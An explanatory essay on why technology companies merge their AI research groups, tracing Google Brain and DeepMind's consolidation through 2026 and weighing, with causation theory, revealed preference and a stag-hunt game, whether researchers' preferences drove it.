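# Why companies merge their AI research groups, and whether researchers want it

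## What industrial AI research groups are and what it means to merge them

An industrial AI research group is a company team that does research on artificial intelligence and has its own leadership, budget and agenda. The big technology companies built up these groups in the 2010s, and some had more than one. Consolidation means joining them into fewer, larger groups under a single chain of command, which several of these companies have done since 2023. The best-known case is Google, which merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023.

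People disagree about why companies merge their AI research groups. Perhaps researchers prefer large, well-equipped teams, and companies are giving them what they want. Perhaps managers want more say over what the researchers work on. Or perhaps computing power has become so expensive that a company can't sensibly split it between two projects. To choose between these explanations, it helps to know why the groups existed at all, because they seemed a strange thing for a company to pay for.

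### Neither a university lab nor a product team

A university lab depends on grants. Professors compete for the money, good students go where the money and the good professors are, and the university takes a share. People in the lab have a lot of say over what they study but don't earn much. A specialist in machine learning (building programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) can earn far more on a product team at a technology company, but the work there is ranking search results or placing ads.

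Google Brain offered researchers the freedom of a university at something like company pay. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), written by a researcher whom Google laid off from Brain that January, describes hundreds of people at Brain and its rivals doing research for its own sake for roughly ten times what a university would pay. For a while, Google tied researchers' promotions to how outsiders rated their work. Many others at Brain looked for ways to make AI systems cheaper to train, which pays for itself. It is harder to explain why Google funded the rest, such as the essayist's own team, which worked on machine learning for smell.

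Companies could also buy equipment that universities couldn't. Eastwood reported in *Study*, a 2023 article for MIT's business school, that industry's AI models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. In 2019 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, the same amount that US government agencies outside the Department of Defense gave universities for all their AI research in 2021.

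Industry and academia also produced different kinds of research. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by their authors' employers. Among papers from 2015, those by all-industry teams were about 74% more likely than those by all-academic teams to be among the most cited. In a separate set of well-known models, industry teams produced 25 of the record-setting systems of 2022 and academic teams produced 2. But academic papers scored higher on novelty, which the researchers measured by how unusual a mix of earlier work each paper cited. That is a rough measure of originality, and "industry" here includes every company author, not just those in protected research groups. Still, the result suggests that company researchers were already less adventurous than academics before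 any of the mergers.

Google started Brain in 2011 as a team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its researchers mostly chose their own topics, which is called bottom-up research. They produced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders set up DeepMind as an independent company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), published when Hassabis gave up the top job. DeepMind made AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Modern Descartes described its culture as top-down, meaning that leaders set the topics and assigned the staff.

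Facebook, now Meta, created FAIR (Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research) in late 2013 and put the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun in charge. By FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook counted FAIR labs in eight cities. By then, a handful of FAIR researchers had also started PyTorch, a free software toolkit that became a standard way to build neural networks.

### Why companies paid for open-ended research

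Companies fund research groups partly to help with hiring. A company that needs several thousand machine learning engineers can afford a few famous researchers to attract them, and Modern Descartes suspected that the smell team was partly there for prestige. The same writer had never considered applying to Apple, which had little presence in the field. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Joelle Pineau, then the company's head of AI research, recalled that Mark Zuckerberg went in person to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to persuade researchers to join. But by 2023 technology companies were cutting their recruiting budgets, and spending on prestige made less sense when they were hiring fewer people.

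Brain also produced occasional breakthroughs, including the transformer, much better automatic translation, the TensorFlow software toolkit and the TPU, Google's own AI chip. All of these began as pure research and later made money. Modern Descartes credited Brain's bottom-up culture. Nobody yet knew what deep learning could do, so managers had little choice but to let researchers decide what to work on. By 2023 managers thought they did know, money was tighter, and they wanted to direct the work. But the same essay lists AlphaGo and AlphaFold among the field's successes, and both came from DeepMind, which it describes as top-down, so the evidence for crediting the culture is weaker than it looks.

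Google also hoped to stay ahead. Its earlier systems for handling data on thousands of machines had given it a lead of five to ten years over competitors, and TensorFlow seemed likely to give it another, but PyTorch, running on Nvidia's chips, overtook TensorFlow within a few years. The number of machine learning researchers was growing by about 25% a year, and the essayist had learned enough in two years to blend in at Brain. Google was also slow to turn its discoveries into products. Researchers were leaving partly out of frustration at this when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on the transformer, in late 2022. By 2023, the hope of staying ahead had weakened more than Google's other reasons. The related hope that publishing papers would grow the whole field to Google's benefit had weakened too.

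The last reason is that a company with experts on staff can turn to them when a rival surprises it. In good years the researchers choose their own work, and in bad years the company assigns it. This reason hadn't weakened by 2023. Google was about to call on its researchers, and Modern Descartes expected managers to steer them toward large language models "first with the carrot, and then the stick". However, researchers who joined for the freedom may leave when it ends.

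All of this is one insider's view. The essayist wrote most of it in December 2022 while worrying about their job, and worked on the kind of project that a company under pressure drops early. Someone from a language model team might have ranked the reasons differently.

### Compute, training runs and frontier models

Systems like ChatGPT changed the cost of research as well as its direction. Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. In a training run, a large cluster of chips works through a huge body of data, and at each step the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions come out a little less wrong. Researchers measure the size of a run by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Some regulations and forecasts use 10²⁶ FLOP as a marker for very large models. Suppose a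 company has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Then the run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

And that is at full speed without a pause, which no real cluster manages.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time, so the standard rises as models improve. According to *Data on AI Models* (2025), a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases about 1,600-fold in five years. Spending has risen too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 commitment for training and running models at about $50 billion, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

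Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so whoever allocates it also decides, in practice, much of what the group studies.

### Five arrangements that people call a merger

In the plain sense, a merger joins two research groups of the same company, such as Brain and DeepMind, into one group with one head, one budget and one agenda. The second chain of command disappears, but the staff may stay in their old offices, hundreds or thousands of miles apart.

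A company pools research when it puts the people and compute of several projects into one project. The groups can stay separate, and everyone may keep their old boss. FAIR and Facebook's Applied Machine Learning team did this on a modest scale, without merging, when they worked together on image recognition. FAIR had found a way to cut one standard training job to under an hour. The applied team used that speed to train on up to 3.5 billion public images, with their hashtags as labels, and reached 85.4% accuracy, which Facebook described as the industry's best published result at the time. If pooling works this well in general, the cost of compute is a reason to share a project but is not enough on its own to justify merging groups.

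Absorption puts a research group inside a division that makes products. In June 2022, Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and sent other AI teams to product engineering (Meta, 2022). FAIR officially kept its mission and leaders. Absorption can also be the opposite of consolidation, as it was here, where Meta was breaking up a central AI organisation and spreading its teams around the company. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, explained that the central teams had struggled to get their work all the way into products. The laid-off Brain researcher said much the same about Google.

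A company can also buy an outside lab without merging it with an existing one, as Google did with DeepMind. DeepMind and Google Brain remained separate for nine years after the purchase.

An acqui-hire gets much of the same result with less paperwork. The company hires a start-up's staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the start-up itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that this was a merger, reasoning that the team and its know-how are the core of a firm in this business. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and rivals paid little attention to its chatbot.

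American law is less settled on the point. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, uses the term "reverse acquihires" for deals like Microsoft's. It includes Meta's deal with Scale AI, in which Meta hired the start-up's founder and paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake. Some senators suspect that companies design such deals to escape merger review, according to a letter publicised by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia did so in its $17 billion licence-and-hire deal with the chip start-up Groq, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia says the deal is good for innovation and consumers.

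### Consolidation is not concentration

Regulators worry about industry concentration, a fall in the number of separate companies able to build leading models. Consolidation also leaves fewer groups, but it happens inside one company, and the two can move in opposite directions. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the field became more concentrated because it lost an independent lab. Google itself became less consolidated because it now had a second major research group alongside Brain. The 2023 merger combined those two groups and didn't change the number of companies.

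Departures can instead make the industry less concentrated. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left with several colleagues in August 2026 to start a company. If the new firm ever builds leading models, it will reduce concentration however tightly Google organises the people who stayed. Google is investing in it, though, so it may not be a fully independent rival.

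How concentrated the industry is today depends on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that a few organisations increasingly control the most advanced systems. Compute is more spread out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's supply, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI labs and Meta's together probably used less than half. Counts of large models can understate concentration, because one company can release a dozen. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but a 10²⁶ FLOP training run will probably be far below the frontier by 2030.

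## Google Brain and DeepMind from 2014 to 2026

Google paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, outbidding Facebook, according to *Inside Google's AI culture clash*, a May 2023 newsletter from The Verge. DeepMind stayed in London, thousands of miles from Brain and Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. TIME reported that the lab also kept a high degree of independence for many years.

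### How the two groups worked

Brain belonged to a larger division, Google Research. Under Jeff Dean, its researchers had wide latitude to choose their topics and publish. Modern Descartes, the laid-off researcher who had worked on smell, lists Brain projects on medical scans, the weather, images of neurons, DNA, music and art. Many of the first machine learning researchers had trained in another science and taught themselves the new methods, and they brought problems from their old fields. By the time of the merger, most new hires had doctorates in machine learning and had only ever approached problems through it. Modern Descartes expected projects that crossed into other sciences to go worse as a result.

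At DeepMind, Hassabis chose large goals, put a team on each and moved staff towards whatever was working. Both groups studied proteins, but labelling them was one interest among many at Brain, while DeepMind assigned a team to a single famous problem and produced AlphaFold. Hassabis also had very good researchers to assign, because DeepMind had spent much of the 2010s hiring from Europe's top universities. Sifted quotes one observer who thought it had "bought academia".

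The Verge's newsletter described Brain and DeepMind as independent fiefdoms. Some Google employees grumbled privately that DeepMind cared more about marketing and hype than about breakthroughs like Brain's transformer. DeepMind's own researchers complained about the layers of internal approval required to submit a paper. Alba and Love wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023) that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might never end up in a product.

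By 2021 the groups were also doing some of the same work. Both were training large language models, which learn to predict text and can then write it, and Google was paying for both efforts. DeepMind published Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. It then published Chinchilla, a much smaller model that beat Gopher because it was trained on far more text. DeepMind concluded that the big models of the day were too large for the amount of text used to train them. Days later, in April 2022, Google Research announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gopher.

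DeepMind's independence was already shrinking. Its leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google in 2021 and failed. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved the lab out of "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact. From that year, Alphabet counted DeepMind's costs as corporate costs, saying that the lab's technology was now going into other parts of the business.

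### The merger of April 2023

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, set out the terms in *Google DeepMind*, a post he wrote with Hassabis. Hassabis (2023) gave his own staff more details in *Announcing Google DeepMind*.

The Brain team left Google Research and joined DeepMind in a new unit, Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chief executive, responsible for Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai. He also took charge of the most important technical projects. The first of these produced Gemini, a series of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

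Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Dean gave up running a research organisation but gained a say in the direction of two.

James Manyika, who already ran teams working on technology and society, took over what remained of Google Research. It kept its work on algorithms and theory, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate, and responsible AI, which means finding and reducing the harms that AI products cause. It also kept some people who built models, so two groups at Google still did that work.

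DeepMind people took several senior research posts in the new unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team, was to lead a new Scientific Board that would oversee the unit's progress and direction. The board would have members from across the merged groups. Zoubin Ghahramani, a leader of Brain, joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product.

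Pichai wrote that putting the talent into "one focused team" backed by Google's computing resources would significantly accelerate progress. Hassabis wanted the staff to work faster, collaborate better and make decisions more simply. Both said the new unit would also help Google build AI more safely and responsibly, and neither mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI.

Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had spent the months before the merger coordinating their efforts. But *Inside Google's AI culture clash* reports that the timing shocked employees in both groups. Some senior people had heard that a merger was at least several months away, if it happened at all. One DeepMind researcher joked on Twitter that DeepMind might be the only company Google had ever acquired twice.

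Modern Descartes thought that both groups had lost. The essayist predicted cancelled projects, departures and fewer middle managers, and expected the clash between Brain's bottom-up habits and DeepMind's top-down ones to wipe out any gain in efficiency. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that came true, since Google doesn't publish a list of the projects it drops. The essayist also predicted, correctly, that the merger was probably a prelude to a bigger restructuring.

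### What moved into Google DeepMind next

Gemini was the merged unit's first big joint project. Its original technical leads were Dean, from Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, from DeepMind. Hassabis started the project in 2023 but soon passed most of the management to deputies, as Cai reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Reuters, August 2026).

In April 2024, a year after the merger, Google removed the remaining overlap. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that every Google Research team focused on building models would move to Google DeepMind. He said this would put compute-intensive model building in one place and make it clear to product teams where to go for models. Google had also combined its machine learning infrastructure teams, partly to allocate compute more sensibly.

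In 2024, Pichai narrowed Google Research's work to computing systems (including quantum computers), the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. It could still study how models learn, but only Google DeepMind would build large models. This completed the consolidation that began in 2023, when Google merged Brain and DeepMind but continued to build large models elsewhere in the company.

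In the same announcement, Google said it was moving Google Research's responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety department, which was doing more of the company's testing. Pichai said these moves would make it clearer who was accountable for what.

The Gemini app team moved into Google DeepMind in October 2024. The team built Google's public chatbot, but had worked in a different part of the company from the people who trained the models behind it. Google wanted quicker feedback between the two groups and faster releases of new models in the app, according to Neowin's *Google moves Gemini app team under DeepMind to better compete with OpenAI*. It also wanted to improve post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour. Peers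 argued in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* that the old arrangement had held Google back against OpenAI and that the fix was overdue. The move gave a unit that had begun as two research groups a mass-market product, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, by then DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second job in the new post of Google's chief AI architect. His task was to get Gemini into products across the company. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that the post made him a senior vice president who answered directly to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View for the job.

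Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind since its early days. He led its work on DQN, a program that learned to play video games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, notes that he had studied under Yann LeCun, who later worked at FAIR. Kavukcuoglu had a reputation inside Google for caring about commercial uses. Even before the move he, not Hassabis, was DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other companies.

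Four people told Cai that in the months after his promotion, Kavukcuoglu became central to deciding Gemini's direction, while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. One said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, backed him. Brin no longer had an executive title but had been working closely with the Gemini teams. In April 2026 he spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged Google DeepMind to move faster.

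On a podcast that same month, Hassabis described the merger as combining Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture, and said the unit had gone back to working like a start-up (The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, 2026). He meant this as praise, but it is roughly what a former Brain researcher might have feared in 2023. His description also leaves out a part of Brain's culture that had survived. Three people told Cai that some staff under the unit's most senior researchers still had unusual freedom to work on things unrelated to training Gemini. The unit had also encouraged employees to take on side projects, and under Hassabis it pursued a wider range of research than its rivals.

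### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. By then, the unit's next flagship model was months late and several prominent researchers had left for rivals. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, describes the new roles.

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai said he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Hassabis would still advise on models and research, from London.

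Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, the Gemini app, and the teams that serve outside developers. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions. Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the unit.

The change resembles Dean's in 2023. Each man had run a research organisation and then became a chief scientist with fewer people to manage. Kavukcuoglu's formal role changed less than it appeared to. He had been a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai for more than a year, and five people told Cai that he had overseen model development for about as long. Until August, he also reported to Hassabis.

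Accounts differ on how willingly Hassabis stepped aside. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises another press report, which drew on a dozen people who knew the company. According to that summary, executives had grown frustrated with Hassabis, and the change was months in preparation and strengthened Brin's influence. The accounts could both be true, since Hassabis may have tired of the job while other executives were growing frustrated with him.

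Minutes after the announcement about Hassabis, news broke that Dean was leaving Google after 27 years. Three colleagues left with him to found Discovery Loop: Vinyals; Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior engineer who had helped build Google's early search infrastructure; and Quoc Le, who, like Dean, had helped start Brain. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson told Axios the two moves were unconnected, although the company had announced them on the same day.

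Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role amid a major leadership shake-up*). It is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. Dean told The New York Times that this would let the founders make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Google will invest in the company and supply cloud computing. Pichai said the two companies would also work together on a research framework for machine learning systems.

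The departures removed both of Gemini's original technical leads. Noam Shazeer, another co-lead, had gone to OpenAI in June, which left Kavukcuoglu as the only co-lead still at Google. The departures also left some researchers without the leaders who had protected their freedom to work on things other than Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their teams or projects.

### Whether power moved to California

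Most of the staff learned of the change as it became public. At a unit-wide meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told them that daily work would stay the same. But they also said several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate reporting structure, two people told Cai. In 2023 and 2024 Google had brought research teams together, but this time it was moving some of the lab's supporting staff into the parent company, which is closer to absorption.

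Many employees thought that Google was taking control away from London. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said so. They thought that losing Hassabis without getting another chief executive meant the rest of Google was partly absorbing the unit. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said that many colleagues were upset at losing their separate identity. Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Workers also described constant background pressure to move things to Mountain View.

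Some employees also pointed out to Axios that Hassabis had been a chief executive while Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. A source with direct knowledge told Cai that some leaders in London had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction after Hassabis reduced his involvement and Kavukcuoglu moved to California.

A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting to Mountain View and said the company remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the unit's leadership would stay. Google DeepMind would also keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research, now under Kavukcuoglu.

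Google's points about who works in London don't contradict the staff's main complaint, which is about who makes the decisions. The facts about that are fairly clear. The person with the final say over Google DeepMind works in Mountain View and reports to Pichai, whereas before August the head of the unit worked in London. The August announcement formalized a shift in control of Gemini that had begun at least a year earlier.

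It is less certain how much research autonomy the unit has lost. Almost all of the evidence comes from anonymous employees, some of whom may have talked to more than one reporter, so the number of accounts may overstate how many people have complained. The employees were also speaking within days of a shock. Whether Kavukcuoglu lets researchers keep working on things other than Gemini will be better evidence of the unit's autonomy than his title or where he is based.

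Some people at Google welcomed the change. One executive told Albergotti that people inside the company felt it would speed up AI development. Senior leaders at Google Cloud expected it to ease their disputes with DeepMind over Google's limited supply of its own AI chips, according to Cai.

### The transfers that followed

Later in August, the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email, broke the news that one of the teams leaving Google DeepMind was its AI responsibility team. The team, of roughly 90 people, was moving to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the move as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

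The team tests whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Some members objected to the transfer. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products, according to Drecksler's summary of the Journal's report, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). In 2024, Pichai had done the opposite, moving responsible AI teams closer to the people building the models.

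## What it would mean for researchers' preferences to drive a merger

The claim that researchers' preferences drove the April 2023 merger of Brain and DeepMind could mean that researchers proposed it, welcomed it, or accepted it because the alternatives were worse. It could also mean that Google merged the groups to attract or keep researchers. The merger surprised employees at both groups, so few of them can have asked for it, though Jeff Dean had asked for something close to it.

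### Four claims about what researchers wanted

Dean told the AI podcast Latent Space that he had written a memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". He thought the overlapping model projects at Brain, Google Research and DeepMind split up Google's best people as well as its chips. He proposed a joint effort to train a single model, which became Gemini. He chose the name because the two organisations were like twins coming together.

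A researcher did make a proposal, but as Dean describes it, the proposal was for pooling, which doesn't require a merger. The memo was a page long at most. Dean hadn't published it when he discussed it again with three other Gemini leaders at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so outsiders can't check whether it also called for one organisation with one boss.

The other leaders welcomed the merger. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying "everyone realized it was the right moment". Noam Shazeer said that one unified team was much better than five small ones. But both men were leading the merged unit's main project, and they were talking to a Google colleague at a product launch. People can also welcome a decision they had no part in, so the leaders' approval was a cause of the merger only if managers expected it and would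 otherwise have dropped the plan.

Acceptance is an even weaker sign that researchers wanted a merger. A Brain researcher who disliked the merger could stay or look for another job, three months after Google had laid off about 12,000 people. Staying would show only that the merged unit looked better than the other options. A merger can succeed if enough people stay, but their staying doesn't explain why anyone started it.

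A company might also merge its groups because it is losing researchers or can't hire them. Gizmodo reported that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, saw some good in the merger. She said Brain had struggled to hire and keep researchers since Google fired her and her colleagues. If Google merged the groups for that reason, researchers' preferences were a cause even if no researcher asked for a merger. Strictly, the cause would be managers' beliefs about what researchers wanted, which could be wrong.

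It also matters what researchers want. Mark Zuckerberg has said that they join Meta partly for the number of chips per researcher, according to Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay*. Merging doesn't raise that number. If two groups each have 100 researchers and 1,000 chips, they have ten chips per person both before and after they merge. The merged group can put all 2,000 chips into one training run, but that helps only the people who want to work on that run. The technology writer M.G. Siegler also quotes Zuckerberg as wanting a small team for this work, "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head".

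### Would the merger have happened anyway?

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Applied to Google, the test is whether the company would still have merged Brain and DeepMind if their researchers had wanted to stay apart and everything else up to early 2023 had been the same. If it would have, their preferences didn't drive the merger.

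Keeping the past fixed is important here because expensive training runs could have made researchers want bigger projects and, separately, made Google want to merge. In that case, the cost of compute caused the merger and researchers' preferences did not. Preferences would still look like a cause if we reasoned that researchers would have wanted small projects only if compute had been cheap, and that with cheap compute Google wouldn't have merged. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking and ruled it out.

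Suppose Google would have given up the merger if half of Brain had threatened to resign, but would have gone ahead if Brain's researchers had not cared either way. Then the researchers had a veto, but their preferences didn't drive the merger.

The test can also fail when an effect has more than one sufficient cause, which Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) calls overdetermination. Perhaps the shock of ChatGPT was enough to make Google merge its groups, and pressure from researchers would have been enough too. If so, removing either one alone would not have prevented the merger, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

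Lewis discussed a related case in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and one holds back when the other fires. The one who fires causes the death, even though the other would have fired if the first had not. Likewise, if Dean's memo persuaded Sundar Pichai a month before he would have reached the same conclusion alone, the memo still caused what followed. To find out whether the memo had this effect, one would need to know who read it and what they did next.

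Lewis later allowed for causes that make an effect much more likely without guaranteeing it. This account suits company decisions better, since they usually involve several people with different motives. Researchers' wishes were an important cause of a merger if they raised its chance from 30% to 80%, but they hardly mattered if they raised it from 78% to 80%.

### What people say and what they choose

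Applying any of these tests requires knowing what researchers wanted. Stated preferences are what people say they want, while revealed preferences are what their choices show they want, given the options and prices they faced. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) includes the condition that the person could also have afforded the option they turned down. A researcher who works in a merged group because the company closed the separate one doesn't meet that condition.

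Statements are easier to collect, but employees may not want to criticise their employer in public. People's preferences can also change to fit their circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists habit and the wish to avoid inner conflict among the possible reasons. A researcher who has come to like the merged group might mistakenly remember having wanted it all along. What researchers said before a merger is therefore better evidence than what they say afterwards.

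Researchers' choices are also imperfect evidence of their preferences, because choices depend on beliefs too. Someone may join a large project because they like it, or because they think small projects are about to lose their compute.

Pay complicates things further because less attractive jobs have to offer something extra. The extra pay needed to make someone accept a less attractive feature of a job is called a compensating differential. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) quotes, as the origin of the modern theory, Adam Smith's argument that the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same area tend to even out.

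Suppose a researcher can earn $300,000 in a job where she picks her own topics, or $400,000 in one where her boss picks them but she gets far more compute. Freedom is worth $150,000 a year to her and the extra compute is worth $80,000. She then values the two jobs as follows:

Freer job: $300,000 + $150,000 = $450,000

Directed job: $400,000 + $80,000 = $480,000

She takes the directed job because it pays $100,000 more and her compensating differential, the value of the freedom she loses minus the value of the compute she gains, is only $70,000. Her choice shows which of the employers' packages she prefers, not that she likes directed research. If the freer job came with the same compute, it would be worth $530,000 to her and she would choose it.

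AI researchers probably differ in how much they value freedom and compute. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) studied workers in general and found that they agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. Features other than pay accounted for half of the variation in what the same worker could earn.

Salaries alone don't reliably show what people dislike about their jobs. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes a 1980 review that found support for the theory that workers are paid more to accept unpleasant conditions, but also "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Google Brain looked like one of these exceptions because it offered both freedom and high pay.

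### Which researchers?

The heads of research groups, their senior staff and their junior staff can want different things from a merger. The heads have their own jobs at stake, because a merged group needs only one head. Dean managed far fewer people after the 2023 merger, so his memo doesn't look like a bid for power, though he may not have foreseen that result.

Senior researchers may not need a merger to get compute. Oriol Vinyals recalled that in Google Brain's early days, when his project ran out of processors, he could tell Jeff Dean, who would double its capacity by changing a number on an internal website. A junior researcher without such connections has more to gain from joining a large, well-supplied project. But when a project has several hundred contributors, it is hard for any one of them to show a future employer what they did.

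Whether a researcher gains from a merger may depend more on their subject than on their rank. A junior specialist in language models could gain from a merger that ends a senior colleague's work on smell.

It is also unclear whether a scientist who manages thousands of people still counts as a researcher. When Google was negotiating to buy DeepMind, the lab had about 55 or 60 people, and Kavukcuoglu reviewed nearly all of their code. Since August 2026 he has run Google DeepMind, including the Gemini app. He presumably still understands what research needs, but when he says that researchers should work in one focused operation, he is mostly talking about how other people should work.

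When asking what caused a merger, it makes sense to count people as managers if they reassign others' work and as researchers if their own work is reassigned, regardless of their training. Dean is hard to classify because Vinyals remembers sitting beside him while he wrote code for a joint project, but by the time of the merger Dean ran a whole research organisation. His memo is good evidence that a technically expert manager wanted to pool the work, but much weaker evidence of what most of Brain wanted.

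### A game for two researchers

Even if every researcher in a company works on its one large project, they may all prefer something else. For example, two researchers, Ann and Bob, might each choose between running a small project and joining a large one. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Bob's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Bob keeps a small project | Bob joins the large project |
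|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps a small project** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann joins the large project** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The small projects are worth 3 each while both survive, perhaps because Ann and Bob share tools and check each other's work. If either leaves, the company moves the compute to the large project and the other small project fails.

Suppose Ann and Bob both have small projects. If Ann alone switches to the large project, her payoff drops from 3 to 2, so she stays, and Bob stays for the same reason. Suppose instead that both are in the large project. If Ann alone leaves, her payoff drops from 2 to 0, so neither moves. Both outcomes are stable, although Ann and Bob each prefer the small projects.

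This is a version of the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. Here the small projects are the deer, because they succeed only if both researchers stick with them, and the large project is the hare.

If Bob keeps his small project with probability *p*, then keeping hers is worth 3*p* to Ann on average, while joining the large project is always worth 2. She should keep hers only if *p* is more than two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more people. Suppose that Ann has four colleagues, that each is 90% likely to stay, and that one departure ruins every small project. The chance that all four stay is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below two-thirds, so Ann should join the large project even though each colleague is very likely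 to stay.

Whoever allocates the compute can choose the outcome. If the company cuts the small projects' compute until they are worth 1 each, each researcher does better by joining the large project, whatever the other does. If it instead guarantees a lone small project enough compute to be worth 2.5, both researchers will keep their small projects.

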